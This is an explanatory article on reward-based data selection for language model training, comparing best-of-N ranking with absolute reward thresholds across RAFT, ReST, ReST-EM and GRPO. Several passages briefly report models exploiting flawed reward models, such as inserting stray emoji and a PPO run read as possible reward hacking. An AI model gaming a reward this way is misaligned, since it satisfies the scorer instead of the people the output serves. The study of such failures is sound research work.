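# Relative ranking versus absolute acceptance thresholds in reward-based data selection

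## How reward scores decide what a model trains on

A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many training methods use this variation by having the model write several answers to a prompt, scoring each one, and training the model on those that score well. The developer needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no human-written solutions.

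Each answer is a candidate, and its score is its reward. The scorer may be a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an answer is. All of these make mistakes. When a scorer passes an unacceptable answer (a false acceptance), the model in training may learn to produce more of whatever caused the mistake.

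A selection rule determines which scored candidates the model trains on. A relative rule keeps the highest-scoring candidates for each prompt, whatever their scores. An absolute rule keeps all and only the candidates whose reward reaches a fixed threshold. The two rules produce similar training data on prompts where the model does well about half the time. When every candidate is bad, the relative rule still keeps one, while the absolute rule keeps none. The choice of rule affects how far training amplifies the scorer's errors, what the model learns from prompts it cannot solve, and whether it keeps answering "I don't know" when that is the right answer.

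### The loop

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces many methods to four steps. The trainer takes some prompts from a collection and has the model generate a set of responses to each. An outside source, either a human or a program, labels the responses good or bad. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the result.

In the simplest case, the last step is ordinary supervised training. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the chosen answer more probable given the prompt, exactly as it would for a solution from a human expert. This step doesn't use the reward, so a selected answer with a reward of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.9. Some recipes generate, select and train only once, while others repeat the cycle, using the improved model to generate the next batch of candidates.

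Davis and Recht point out that the loop only makes existing behaviour more frequent. Under any selection rule, the starting model must therefore already produce good answers occasionally.

### Three rules on one table

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates selection with a table of five prompts with four candidate answers each. The version below adds a sixth prompt for which every candidate scores poorly, with the best earning 0.20. The three columns on the right list the rewards of the answers that each rule keeps.

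| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Best per prompt | Top five overall | Threshold 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | none | none |

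The simplest relative rule keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. It is usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates per prompt. Here it selects six training answers, one per row, including the 0.20 answer to prompt 6. If that answer is wrong, but slightly less wrong than the other candidates, the model still trains on it.

The middle rule, which Lambert calls "top overall pairs", is pool ranking. It ranks the candidates of all prompts together and keeps the top share, here five of 24. The selection includes two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompts 5 or 6. Prompt 5's best answer scores 0.6 and may be decent, but it is dropped because five other candidates score higher. The effective cutoff is 0.7 in this batch and will be different in the next.

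A threshold of 0.6 keeps eight answers, with at least one for each of the first five prompts and none for the sixth. The number of answers kept depends on their scores, so a weaker model would have had fewer kept.

If the scorer halved every reward in the table, best-per-prompt and pool ranking would select the same answers, because halving doesn't change the order. The threshold would keep nothing, because the highest reward would be 0.45. Anyone who uses an absolute rule therefore has to trust the scores' actual values, not just their order, and revisit the threshold whenever the scorer changes.

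An error that affects only one prompt causes more trouble. Suppose the scorer is too strict on the topic of prompt 5, and its four rewards should each be 0.3 higher. With the corrected rewards, best-per-prompt again selects the same answers, but pool ranking would take two answers from prompt 5 and none from prompt 1, and the threshold would accept all four of prompt 5's answers instead of one. Pool ranking and the threshold both compare scores across prompts, so they work less well when those scores are not comparable. This is the best reason to prefer a relative rule such as best-per-prompt, and it matters more for a learned reward model than for a program that checks a sum.

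A selection method can also combine ranking with a threshold. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) compares ways of choosing among the same five candidate chains of reasoning, scored by how much each one helps to predict the item a user wants. Keeping the highest scorer, provided its score was positive, improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 27.1% over a random choice. Keeping the first candidate with a positive score did slightly worse than a random choice. In that setting at least, a positive score alone was little guide to which candidate to keep, and the improvement came from choosing the highest scorer.

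A method's name does not reliably show which selection rule it uses. Lambert calls the whole loop "rejection sampling" and notes that it has no canonical implementation. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use the term for best-of-N, whereas the statistical method of that name accepts or rejects each sample separately and can therefore reject them all. RAFT and ReST, two well-known methods from 2023, differ in whether they select samples by relative rank or by an absolute threshold.

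### How hard each rule pushes

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much selection changes the probabilities of a model's answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from the distribution after selection, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A shift of 0.69 nats means that a typical answer has become twice as probable, and a shift of 4.6 nats means that it has become a hundred times as probable.

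For best-of-N the calculation is short. Replace each answer's reward by its rank among all the answers the model might give to that prompt, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer has a rank u that is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N has rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density comes to

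ln N − (N−1)/N,

or 1.20 nats for N = 8. The rewards themselves have dropped out. Whether the eight candidates are all excellent or all dreadful, the formula gives 1.20.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula, which researchers long quoted as an equality, is an upper bound for every prompt. The bound is nearly exact when the model has a great many possible answers, each improbable, but it can be far off when a few answers have most of the probability. In the paper's example, a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, and one is better. Selection can at most double the better answer's probability, so the shift never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The paper also proves that the best of N answers beats a fresh random answer at most N/(N+1) of the time,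 or eight times in nine for N = 8.

If a share p of the model's answers to a prompt passes the threshold, dropping the rest multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1/p, and the shift is −ln p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the result the filtered model and shows that no other distribution containing only passing answers is closer to the original, so −ln p is the smallest shift that guarantees a pass. Filtering also preserves the relative probabilities of the passing answers. If one passing answer was twice as likely as another before the filter, it is still twice as likely afterward, even if the first scored 0.6 and the second 0.9. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this property as the basis for a training method meant to preserve variety.

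| Share of answers that pass | Shift from the threshold (nats) | Upper bound for best-of-8 (nats) | Chance that eight samples contain no pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.20 | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.20 | 92% |

A relative rule such as best-of-N applies a fixed amount of selection pressure, so the quality of the kept answers varies. An absolute threshold holds every kept answer to the same minimum score, and the pressure depends on what share of answers pass. Best-of-8 applies about as much pressure as a threshold that 30% of answers pass. Matching a threshold that only 1% pass would take roughly 270 candidates per prompt.

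The last column of the table shows that the 4.6 nats are mostly theoretical on a hard prompt, meaning one where the model rarely or never produces an acceptable answer. With eight samples and a 1% pass rate, the threshold leaves the prompt out of training 92% of the time. In the remaining cases there is usually a single passing answer, and the model trains on that one. Best-of-8 also has less effect on such a prompt if the reward is only pass or fail. In the same 92% of cases, all eight candidates score zero, so the rule picks one at random and the model trains on a failure. The actual shift is about 0.09 nats, far below the bound, and improves the training data very little.

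The difference between the rules grows over repeated rounds of selection and training. As training raises the pass rate from 50% to 90% and beyond, the shift a fixed threshold produces in the model shrinks towards zero. With graded rewards, best-of-8 continues to shift the model by up to 1.20 nats in every round, long after all the candidates have become acceptable. By then, the top candidate may outscore the others mostly because of errors in the scorer.

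An absolute rule doesn't automatically protect against such errors either, if the threshold is high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an independent error, and examines the answers above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If very large errors are sufficiently rare, true quality rises with the threshold. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme overestimates are comparatively common, the selected answers end up no better than unselected ones, because an extreme reward then almost always comes from an extreme error. This result describes a limit rather than a fixed threshold such as 0.6, but it does mean that the height of the threshold matters as well as the kind of rule.

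Acceptance thresholds can be quite low in practice. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports a run that kept only generations scoring at least 0.5, which left 204,181 of 357,300 samples (57.1%), a shift of 0.56 nats from the full pool. Fine-tuning on the kept samples did not improve on the starting model on several benchmarks, and it consistently did worse than a method that weighted samples by their reward. The weak selection may partly explain these results, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

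An absolute rule also shifts the training data towards easy prompts, because they yield more passing answers. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from a model with four billion parameters and kept the correct ones. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, about 7%. Five problems had no correct answers, so they were left out of the training data.

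The trainer can undo part of this by averaging over the accepted answers to each prompt, so that a prompt with one accepted answer counts as much as a prompt with eight. Davis and Recht prove that this is nearly equivalent to maximising the logarithm of the pass probability rather than the probability itself. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so hard prompts get extra weight, though a prompt with no accepted answers still contributes nothing.

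### Dropping bad answers and pushing them down

The methods described so far filter answers and train the model only on the ones they keep. Reinforcement learning methods can also use the bad answers. They give each candidate an advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, and training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Older methods train a second large network to predict the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network and uses the average reward of the candidates for the same prompt. It then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards:

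advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a maths question that the model attempts four times, scoring 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt had been right, it would have received +1.73 and each failure −0.58. *SPPO* (2026) shows that when a share p of the group passes, each pass receives an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer a success or failure is within the group, the more strongly training reinforces or discourages it.

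If all the candidates pass, or all fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1−p)^G, where G is the number of candidates and p is the chance that each one passes. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate and a group of eight, the probability is 92%. An acceptance threshold leaves nothing to train on equally often, because both methods need at least one candidate to pass.

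GRPO with pass/fail rewards therefore combines an absolute pass mark with a relative comparison within each group, and a failed answer never receives a positive advantage. With graded rewards, a poor answer can score above its group's average, as the 0.20 answer to prompt 6 does, and GRPO then reinforces it.

In the group that scored 1, 0, 0, 1, filtering gives the answers weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1, while GRPO gives them +1, −1, −1 and +1. Despite these different weights, both methods would move the model in the same direction on a given prompt if they had unlimited fresh samples and took very small steps. *Limite 1B* (2026) shows that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, moves the model in the same direction as filtering when rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged. This is because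 probabilities add up to one, so making good answers more likely makes the others less likely, even if those others are left out of training.

Filtering and GRPO give different results in real training, which uses a handful of samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that filtering copies successful answers whole, including steps that had nothing to do with the success. Suppose all four attempts above open with the same needless restatement of the question. Filtering makes that opening more likely, once for each of the two successful attempts. Under GRPO, the two successful attempts push its likelihood up and the two failed ones push it down by the same amount, so it doesn't change.

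In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO beat filtering by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on held-out problems, depending on the set of prompts, when both methods used the same prompts and checker. Most of GRPO's gain over the starting model came from hard problems when the training set included some. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the filtered models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. But GRPO also drew fresh answers from the current model at each of its 300 steps, while filtering used a single batch from the starting model. Refreshing that batch over three rounds closed about 30% of the gap on one set of prompts, and Chaudhry cites earlier studies in which filtering with constant refreshing came close to GRPO. The experiment covered only one artificial task and one small model, and it did not measure how much of the remaining gap is due to the negative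 advantages.

Signed advantages also make a scorer's false rejections more harmful. When a checker fails a correct answer because of its formatting, filtering loses one training example. But if other answers in the group passed, GRPO gives that answer a negative advantage, which trains the model to produce it less often. The same happens to an honest "I don't know" if the scorer gives it zero.

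## RAFT and ReST: two 2023 methods with opposite selection rules

RAFT and ReST both repeat a cycle of sampling, selection and fine-tuning, but they select samples differently. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), published in April 2023, selects them by relative rank. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023), published that August, uses an absolute reward threshold and applies the method to translation models. The models in both sets of experiments are small by current standards, but later methods still use one of these two rules or combine them.

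### RAFT: the best of K answers

In each round of RAFT, the current model writes K answers to every prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the top answer to each prompt. The next round starts from the fine-tuned model. The RAFT paper calls 1/K, the fraction of answers kept, the acceptance ratio. The term is a little misleading, because the top answer is kept even if its reward is low. With K = 32, a setting from the paper's language experiments, the best-of-N formula gives a shift of up to 2.5 nats per round, about the same as a threshold that 8% of answers pass.

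The developers' case for ranking starts from the reward models of the time. They trained two, with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on a public collection of human choices between pairs of assistant replies. The larger one agreed with held-out human choices 82% of the time and the smaller one 76%. For comparison with RAFT, they also ran Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO works best when the starting model's average reward is near zero, so they had to subtract 4.82 from the smaller reward model's scores and 14.4 from the larger one's. A threshold of 10 would therefore be far above a typical answer's score under the smaller reward model and well below it under the larger one, although both were trained on the same data. RAFT needs no such correction, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking.

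Ranking also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. This helped because the smaller reward model was overconfident. When it predicted a strong preference for one answer, people agreed less often than predicted.

The developers also argued that the reward model's scores are "meaningless" for comparisons across prompts, because a model of this kind learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) similarly concludes that such a model can rank candidates but provides no threshold for an acceptable one.

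To test how much scoring errors matter, the developers corrupted the rewards in three ways while training LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta:

- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward.
- They picked about one prompt in five, shifted the rewards of all its answers by a common amount between −0.75 and +1, and added noise to them.
- They applied the same kind of shift and noise to about one answer in five, independently of the prompt.

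PPO learned much more slowly under corruption and ended with a lower true reward. RAFT stayed closer to its uncorrupted run in every case and did well when the shift depended only on the prompt.

Adding the same amount to the reward scores of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change which one RAFT keeps. Errors in the scores of individual answers can, so RAFT sometimes keeps the second- or fifth-best answer. The developers suggest that training still works because even those answers are much better than the model's average. But the experiment compares RAFT with PPO, which differs from it in far more than the use of ranking, and doesn't include a method that uses a threshold.

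A second experiment tested the effect of a poor reward model. The developers treated their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained LLaMA-7B against two weaker ones, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Under both RAFT and PPO, the weak and gold scores rose together at first, but the gold score later fell while the weak score kept rising or levelled off. With the weakest reward model, RAFT's gold score peaked much higher than PPO's but then dropped considerably. The decline was milder with the better of the two weak models. The developers advise stopping early, once the score used in training levels off, which fits RAFT's selection rule because it stays just as strict after the easy improvements have run out.

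Ranking does not protect against an error that favours the same feature in answers to every prompt. In an early run, the reward model wrongly rewarded emoji and the "#" sign. Answers containing them ranked first, and the language model soon began putting them in random places. The developers noticed when the selected answers suddenly became less varied, and they cleaned or deleted these answers before training. In effect, they added an absolute test to a relative rule, since an answer with stray emoji was now unacceptable even if it ranked first. In another experiment, a model trained to write positive film reviews came to recommend the film in much the same words for most prompts.

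The RAFT paper also warns that training can stall if the starting model never produces a good answer, and suggests starting with some expert demonstrations. In a test with an image generator, the prompt "monet style cat" usually produced a picture with no cat. Training worked because the generator occasionally included one, and RAFT kept only one image in 20, which was strict enough to select those cases. If all 20 pictures had lacked a cat, RAFT would still have selected the most Monet-like one.

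On the tasks where selection worked, RAFT roughly matched PPO. In the first version's test of toxic language, RAFT reduced the average toxicity score of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 0.198 to 0.104, while PPO reduced it to 0.108. On a 125-million-parameter model, PPO did slightly better, with a score of 0.121 against RAFT's 0.124.

### Which answers RAFT ranked together

Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST that takes only one training step per batch of samples and sets its threshold at a fixed quantile of the rewards in the current samples. Because this threshold moves with the samples, the selection rule is relative. Their description doesn't specify whether the quantile covers all the prompts together or each prompt separately.

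RAFT's first and final versions differ in how they treat ranking across prompts. The first version includes a variant for training on an existing dataset. It keeps a single pool of examples from all prompts and adds a new example only if its reward exceeds the lowest in the pool. This pool ranking is well described as a quantile cutoff on all the current rewards. The final version calls it "global ranking" and presents it as an option, in which the model writes one answer to each prompt and the trainer keeps the top 1/K of the whole batch. The developers concede that global ranking makes better use of the samples when rewards are comparable across prompts. Because they thought the rewards were not comparable, they "mainly adopt the local ranking in this version", ranking answers within each prompt.

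*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes the final version of RAFT, which uses the highest-reward output for each prompt. Both descriptions of RAFT are fair, but they refer to different algorithms. The earlier version ranked outputs across the whole pool and kept a fixed quantile. Like a threshold, this can leave a hard prompt out of training, so the earlier version was closer to ReST than the one people usually mean today.

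The difference between the two methods also shrinks when rewards are pass/fail. Singh and colleagues note that RAFT then becomes an instance of their filtering method, and a later pass/fail version of RAFT for maths problems trains only on correct answers.

### ReST: a threshold that rises

ReST separates data generation from training. In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence. ReST adds these to the original human translations and scores them all with a reward model. In an Improve step, it drops every translation, human or generated, whose reward does not exceed a threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Sampling takes the most compute, so several Improve steps reuse the pool from one Grow step, each with a higher threshold than the last.

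The first threshold must exceed the pool's average reward. Suppose four translations score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, for an average of 0.675. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the last two, which average 0.85, and a model that imitated them faithfully would score above the old average. Gulcehre and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that each round of filtering improves the model. The argument applies only to the reward model's scores, so the translations themselves may not be better.

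In the ReST experiments, rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and the thresholds came from the fixed list 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.0 keeps every sample. The average reward was at most 0.7 on all three datasets, so the later thresholds satisfied the condition. Runs with fewer steps skipped some of the lower thresholds.

ReST's rule is therefore absolute within a single Improve step, which applies the same threshold to every sentence. It is less so over a whole run, because the trainer chooses the threshold based partly on the model's current average reward. For example, once training has raised the average to 0.78, the next cycle cannot start from 0.7 again. This keeps the selection from weakening as the model improves, but each higher threshold leaves fewer examples. Models overfit small datasets quickly, so ReST lowers the learning rate with each Improve step.

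The main comparison with reinforcement learning used IWSLT 2014, a collection of German sentences with English translations. The model generated 100 candidate translations per sentence, or about 16 million in all. The average rewards below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
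| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps in the second | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on the model's own translations without any filter added one point. Filtering the same pool with rising thresholds added another 5.9 points, so most of the gain from the first cycle came from selection. A second Grow step, which doubled the number of samples, added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on an internal English–Chinese dataset.

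The comparison with PPO looks very favourable to ReST. PPO's average reward was only 0.7 points above that of supervised training, and its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues take the fall as a sign of possible reward hacking. That may be right, but a model that had successfully exploited the reward function would normally have a high reward, and PPO's was not high. Poor tuning or unstable training could also explain the result. Whatever the cause, the comparison covers two whole training methods, so it cannot show how much of ReST's advantage comes from its threshold.

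In ReST's human evaluation, raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant scored higher than the supervised model, but ranking the variants by human score gave a different order than ranking them by reward. The raters scored the variant with a single Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step increased the reward further.

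Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it was trained on. They had already found that its score sometimes went up when a translation simply repeated the sentence, regardless of quality. Its scores also varied widely among translations that people rated 3 or lower, probably because its training data consisted mostly of good ones. A threshold filter is meant to remove bad translations, but this wide spread of scores lets some of them through.

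ReST's absolute threshold did not prevent over-optimisation. ReST raised the threshold to 0.99, near the top of the scale, where a high score is more likely to include an overestimate, then trained on the samples that passed and sampled again. The best-of-N results also suggest over-optimisation. When the trained model generated 200 candidates per sentence and the reward model picked one, the average reward reached 1, the highest possible value, and exceeded that of the human reference translations. Some of the selected translations may have been better than the references, but once they all have a perfect score, the reward model can no longer distinguish further improvement from exploitation.

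### Easy prompts and the cap in ReST-EM

Raising a threshold increases its bias towards easy prompts. Suppose the model writes 100 translations of each of two sentences. The rewards average 0.8 for the easy sentence and 0.6 for the hard one, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how many translations would pass on average.

| Threshold | Easy sentence | Hard sentence |
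| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the easy sentence supplies about five times as many examples as the hard one. At 0.9 it supplies more than a hundred times as many, and most sentences like the hard one drop out of training. A rule that kept the best tenth of each sentence's translations would take ten from each.

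Gulcehre and colleagues recognise that a single threshold can leave harder sentences with no training data. Their pool also contains the human reference translations, so a hard sentence can still contribute its reference if the reward model scores it highly enough.

Singh and colleagues had to deal with the imbalance more directly in ReST-EM, which adapts ReST to problems with checkable answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Every threshold between 0 and 1 therefore selects the same solutions, so ReST-EM drops the rising schedule. It also leaves out the human-written solutions and restarts from the original model in each round, rather than fine-tuning the previous round's model. On programming tasks, restarting gave similar results on the benchmark used for training and better results on a different benchmark.

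The models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, wrote 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 to each one in APPS, a set of programming tasks. The trainer kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without the cap, a MATH problem that the model solves 95% of the time would supply about 30 training examples, while one that it solves a quarter of the time would supply about eight. The cap reduces the 30 to ten, so easy and moderately hard problems supply similar numbers of examples. The hardest problems still supply far fewer, with only one or two from a problem that the model solves 5% of the time. Davis and Recht's averaging would give all solved problems equal weight.

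Neither correction helps when none of a prompt's samples is accepted. For one comparison, Singh and colleagues collected the MATH training problems for which the model had produced at least one correct solution. There were about 5,000 out of 7,500, so roughly a third of the problems had none. For such problems, an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), shows the model the correct answer and asks for a solution that leads to it. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that this produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts these solutions, so some of those STaR adds are false acceptances.

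ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 points for the largest. The gains on APPS were similar. When Singh and colleagues grouped the MATH problems by the original model's success rate, every group improved. The gains were largest on problems the model had solved 25% to 75% of the time, not on those it had solved less often. This pattern would be expected if the hardest problems contributed little training data, though they might also have improved least just because they are hard. The main experiments do not vary the cap, so its contribution is unknown.

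Some evidence suggests that more solutions per problem help, up to a point. Singh and colleagues trained one model on a single randomly chosen correct solution to each of the 5,000 problems, a cap of one. It beat a model trained on one human-written solution to each of the same problems. The full method, with up to ten solutions per problem and several rounds, did better still, but it differed in the number of rounds as well as the cap.

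Repeating the cycle helped on MATH, where accuracy reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples per problem. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, the second round improved training results but made test results worse. The filter was accepting correct programs, but more and more of them solved the same problems.

### Requiring the best candidate to pass a threshold

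*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, from 2026, combines the two rules. For each example, a larger model writes five candidate pieces of reasoning about what a shopper will want next. A second model estimates the probability of the item the shopper chose, first from the shopping history alone and then with the reasoning added. The reasoning's utility is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. The method keeps the candidate with the highest utility if that utility is above zero, and otherwise keeps none.

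Zero on this scale separates reasoning that made the right item more probable from reasoning that made it less probable. It usually has no such clear meaning for a learned reward model. The test still removed very little. On the video-games dataset, 94% of candidates had a positive utility, and only 1,157 of 49,133 examples (2.4%) had no candidate that passed. The other two datasets lost 2.4% and 3.2% of their examples.

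The failures were clustered, though. If the 6% of candidates that failed were spread at random, all five candidates for an example would fail less than once in a million examples. Instead, the rejected examples account for about 40% of all failures on that dataset. Some of these examples may be hard, but the test can also reject very easy ones. When the shopping history already makes the next item almost certain, no reasoning can raise its probability much, so even good reasoning may score close to zero. About 2% of candidates in the video-games dataset and 11% in the office-products dataset belonged to such examples.

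Ranking accounted for most of the selection. On the video-games data, the selected candidates had an average utility of 3.72 nats, against 3.16 for all candidates. The selected reasoning typically made the right item about 41 times as probable as the history alone did, compared with about 24 times for an average candidate.

When a rule combines ranking with an absolute threshold, raising the threshold can give it more influence over which data is selected. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) has a group of models answer questions about images and score one another's answers. An answer can be the preferred half of a training pair only if its reward is at least 0.85, and the trainer can use best-of-N to improve the candidates before applying that test. If a prompt's best answer scores 0.8, the prompt supplies no preferred answer.

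### Comparisons on a single pool of candidates

We can learn little about the two selection rules by comparing RAFT's published results with ReST's, because the tasks, models and reward models all differ. A fair test would apply both rules to the same candidates with the same scores, then train identical models on what each rule selects.

Gulcehre and colleagues come closest to this in an appendix. On IWSLT 2014, they replaced the single threshold with a separate one for each source sentence, set at a chosen percentile of the rewards for its translations. The 90th percentile, for example, keeps the best tenth of each sentence's translations, however good or bad they are. Results improved as the percentile rose and levelled off after the 90th. Overall, they were "generally similar" to those with the single threshold.

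Another variant set each sentence's threshold between the average and the maximum reward of its own candidates. A threshold halfway between them would be 0.75 for a sentence with an average of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.9, but 0.2 for one with an average of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.3. This rule is also relative, since a sentence's best translation always passes unless all its translations have the same score. It performed much like the percentile rule. The number of Improve steps and the schedule of thresholds greatly affected the final score, perhaps more than the choice between a relative and an absolute rule did.

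The choice may still matter. The comparison covers one dataset and a very small model, and it measures success by the average score from the same reward model that selected the data. That average can hide a gain on easy sentences and a loss on hard ones. The comparison also lacks human ratings, which in the main experiments had disagreed with the reward model about which variant was best. Translation is also a mild test, because a poor translation usually still conveys part of the meaning, whereas a failed solution to a maths problem may contain nothing worth learning.

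The recommendation study is a cleaner experiment because its variants shared the same candidates as well as the same training. It measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which is higher the nearer the right item is to the top of a list of ten. Choosing a candidate at random scored 0.0587, choosing the first with positive utility scored 0.0594, and choosing the best, provided its utility was positive, scored 0.0746. The best-and-positive rule therefore beat the first-positive rule by 25.6%. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* reports a gain of 37.1% in its text, which would place the first-positive rule below random choice, but its table shows the two almost level. The first-positive rule can hardly do better than random choice when 94% of candidates pass its threshold. No variant kept the best candidate without requiring positive utility, so the experiment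 doesn't show whether the threshold added anything to the ranking. It also didn't test a stricter threshold.

The code for Lambert's chapter *Rejection Sampling* offers a better design for a full comparison. It generates and scores one shared set of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, and trains a separate model on each selection. One configuration keeps the highest-scoring solution to each problem, and another keeps the highest-scoring solutions overall. Each has a control that selects solutions at random. If training on the selected solutions works no better than training on the random ones, either the reward model cannot separate good solutions from bad or the candidates do not differ enough.

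The chapter gives no results from these runs, and none of its four configurations uses an absolute threshold. No published experiment seems to compare training on the best answer per prompt, the top share of the pool and the answers above a threshold, using the same candidates and reporting results separately for easy and hard prompts. Adding a threshold to Lambert's setup would supply most of what is missing. The setup already judges the trained models by whether their final answers are correct, not by the reward model that selected their training data.

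## Best-of-N with an option to reject every answer

RAFT's developers ranked answers within each prompt because they doubted that reward scores were comparable across prompts. An absolute threshold needs a reference point on the reward scale that means the same thing for every prompt. Researchers have tried several ways to set one, and the most direct is to let annotators reject all the answers they see.

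### Why comparisons leave the zero undefined

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. If two answers score 2 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first one 82% of the time. Scores of −1 and −2.5 give the same prediction. As *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out, a trainer could add any constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt, and a different constant for each prompt, without changing how well the model fits its data.

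A score of 2 can therefore belong to an excellent answer on one prompt and to the least bad of several useless answers on another. A trained network's scores for each prompt include some constant, but the comparisons don't determine its value.

*Helping or Herding?* raises the problem for ensembles, in which several reward models score the same answer and the trainer uses, say, the lowest score. If the models' scores are offset by different constants, the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant rather than the one that, apart from its constant, rates the answer least favorably. The paper adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls the rewards to opposite sides of zero, so the two answers above would score about 0.75 and −0.75, and it makes scores from different models comparable. But when both answers are bad, the less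 bad one still gets a positive score, so a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable.

Another approach compares every answer with a reference answer. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) defines a good answer as one that people would prefer to the reference. It subtracts the reference's reward from each answer's reward, uses the difference to predict the probability that the answer beats the reference, and takes the logarithm of that probability as the new reward. Raising the difference from −2 to 0 adds 1.43 to the new reward, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11, so training gains little from improving an answer that is already well above the reference.

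The choice of reference determines how good an answer must be to score above zero. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a random answer from the starting model. This takes little compute, but on a hard prompt the random answer is probably wrong, and a slightly better wrong answer will score above zero. A human-written reference would set a higher bar, but it would require the human solutions that these training methods are meant to do without.

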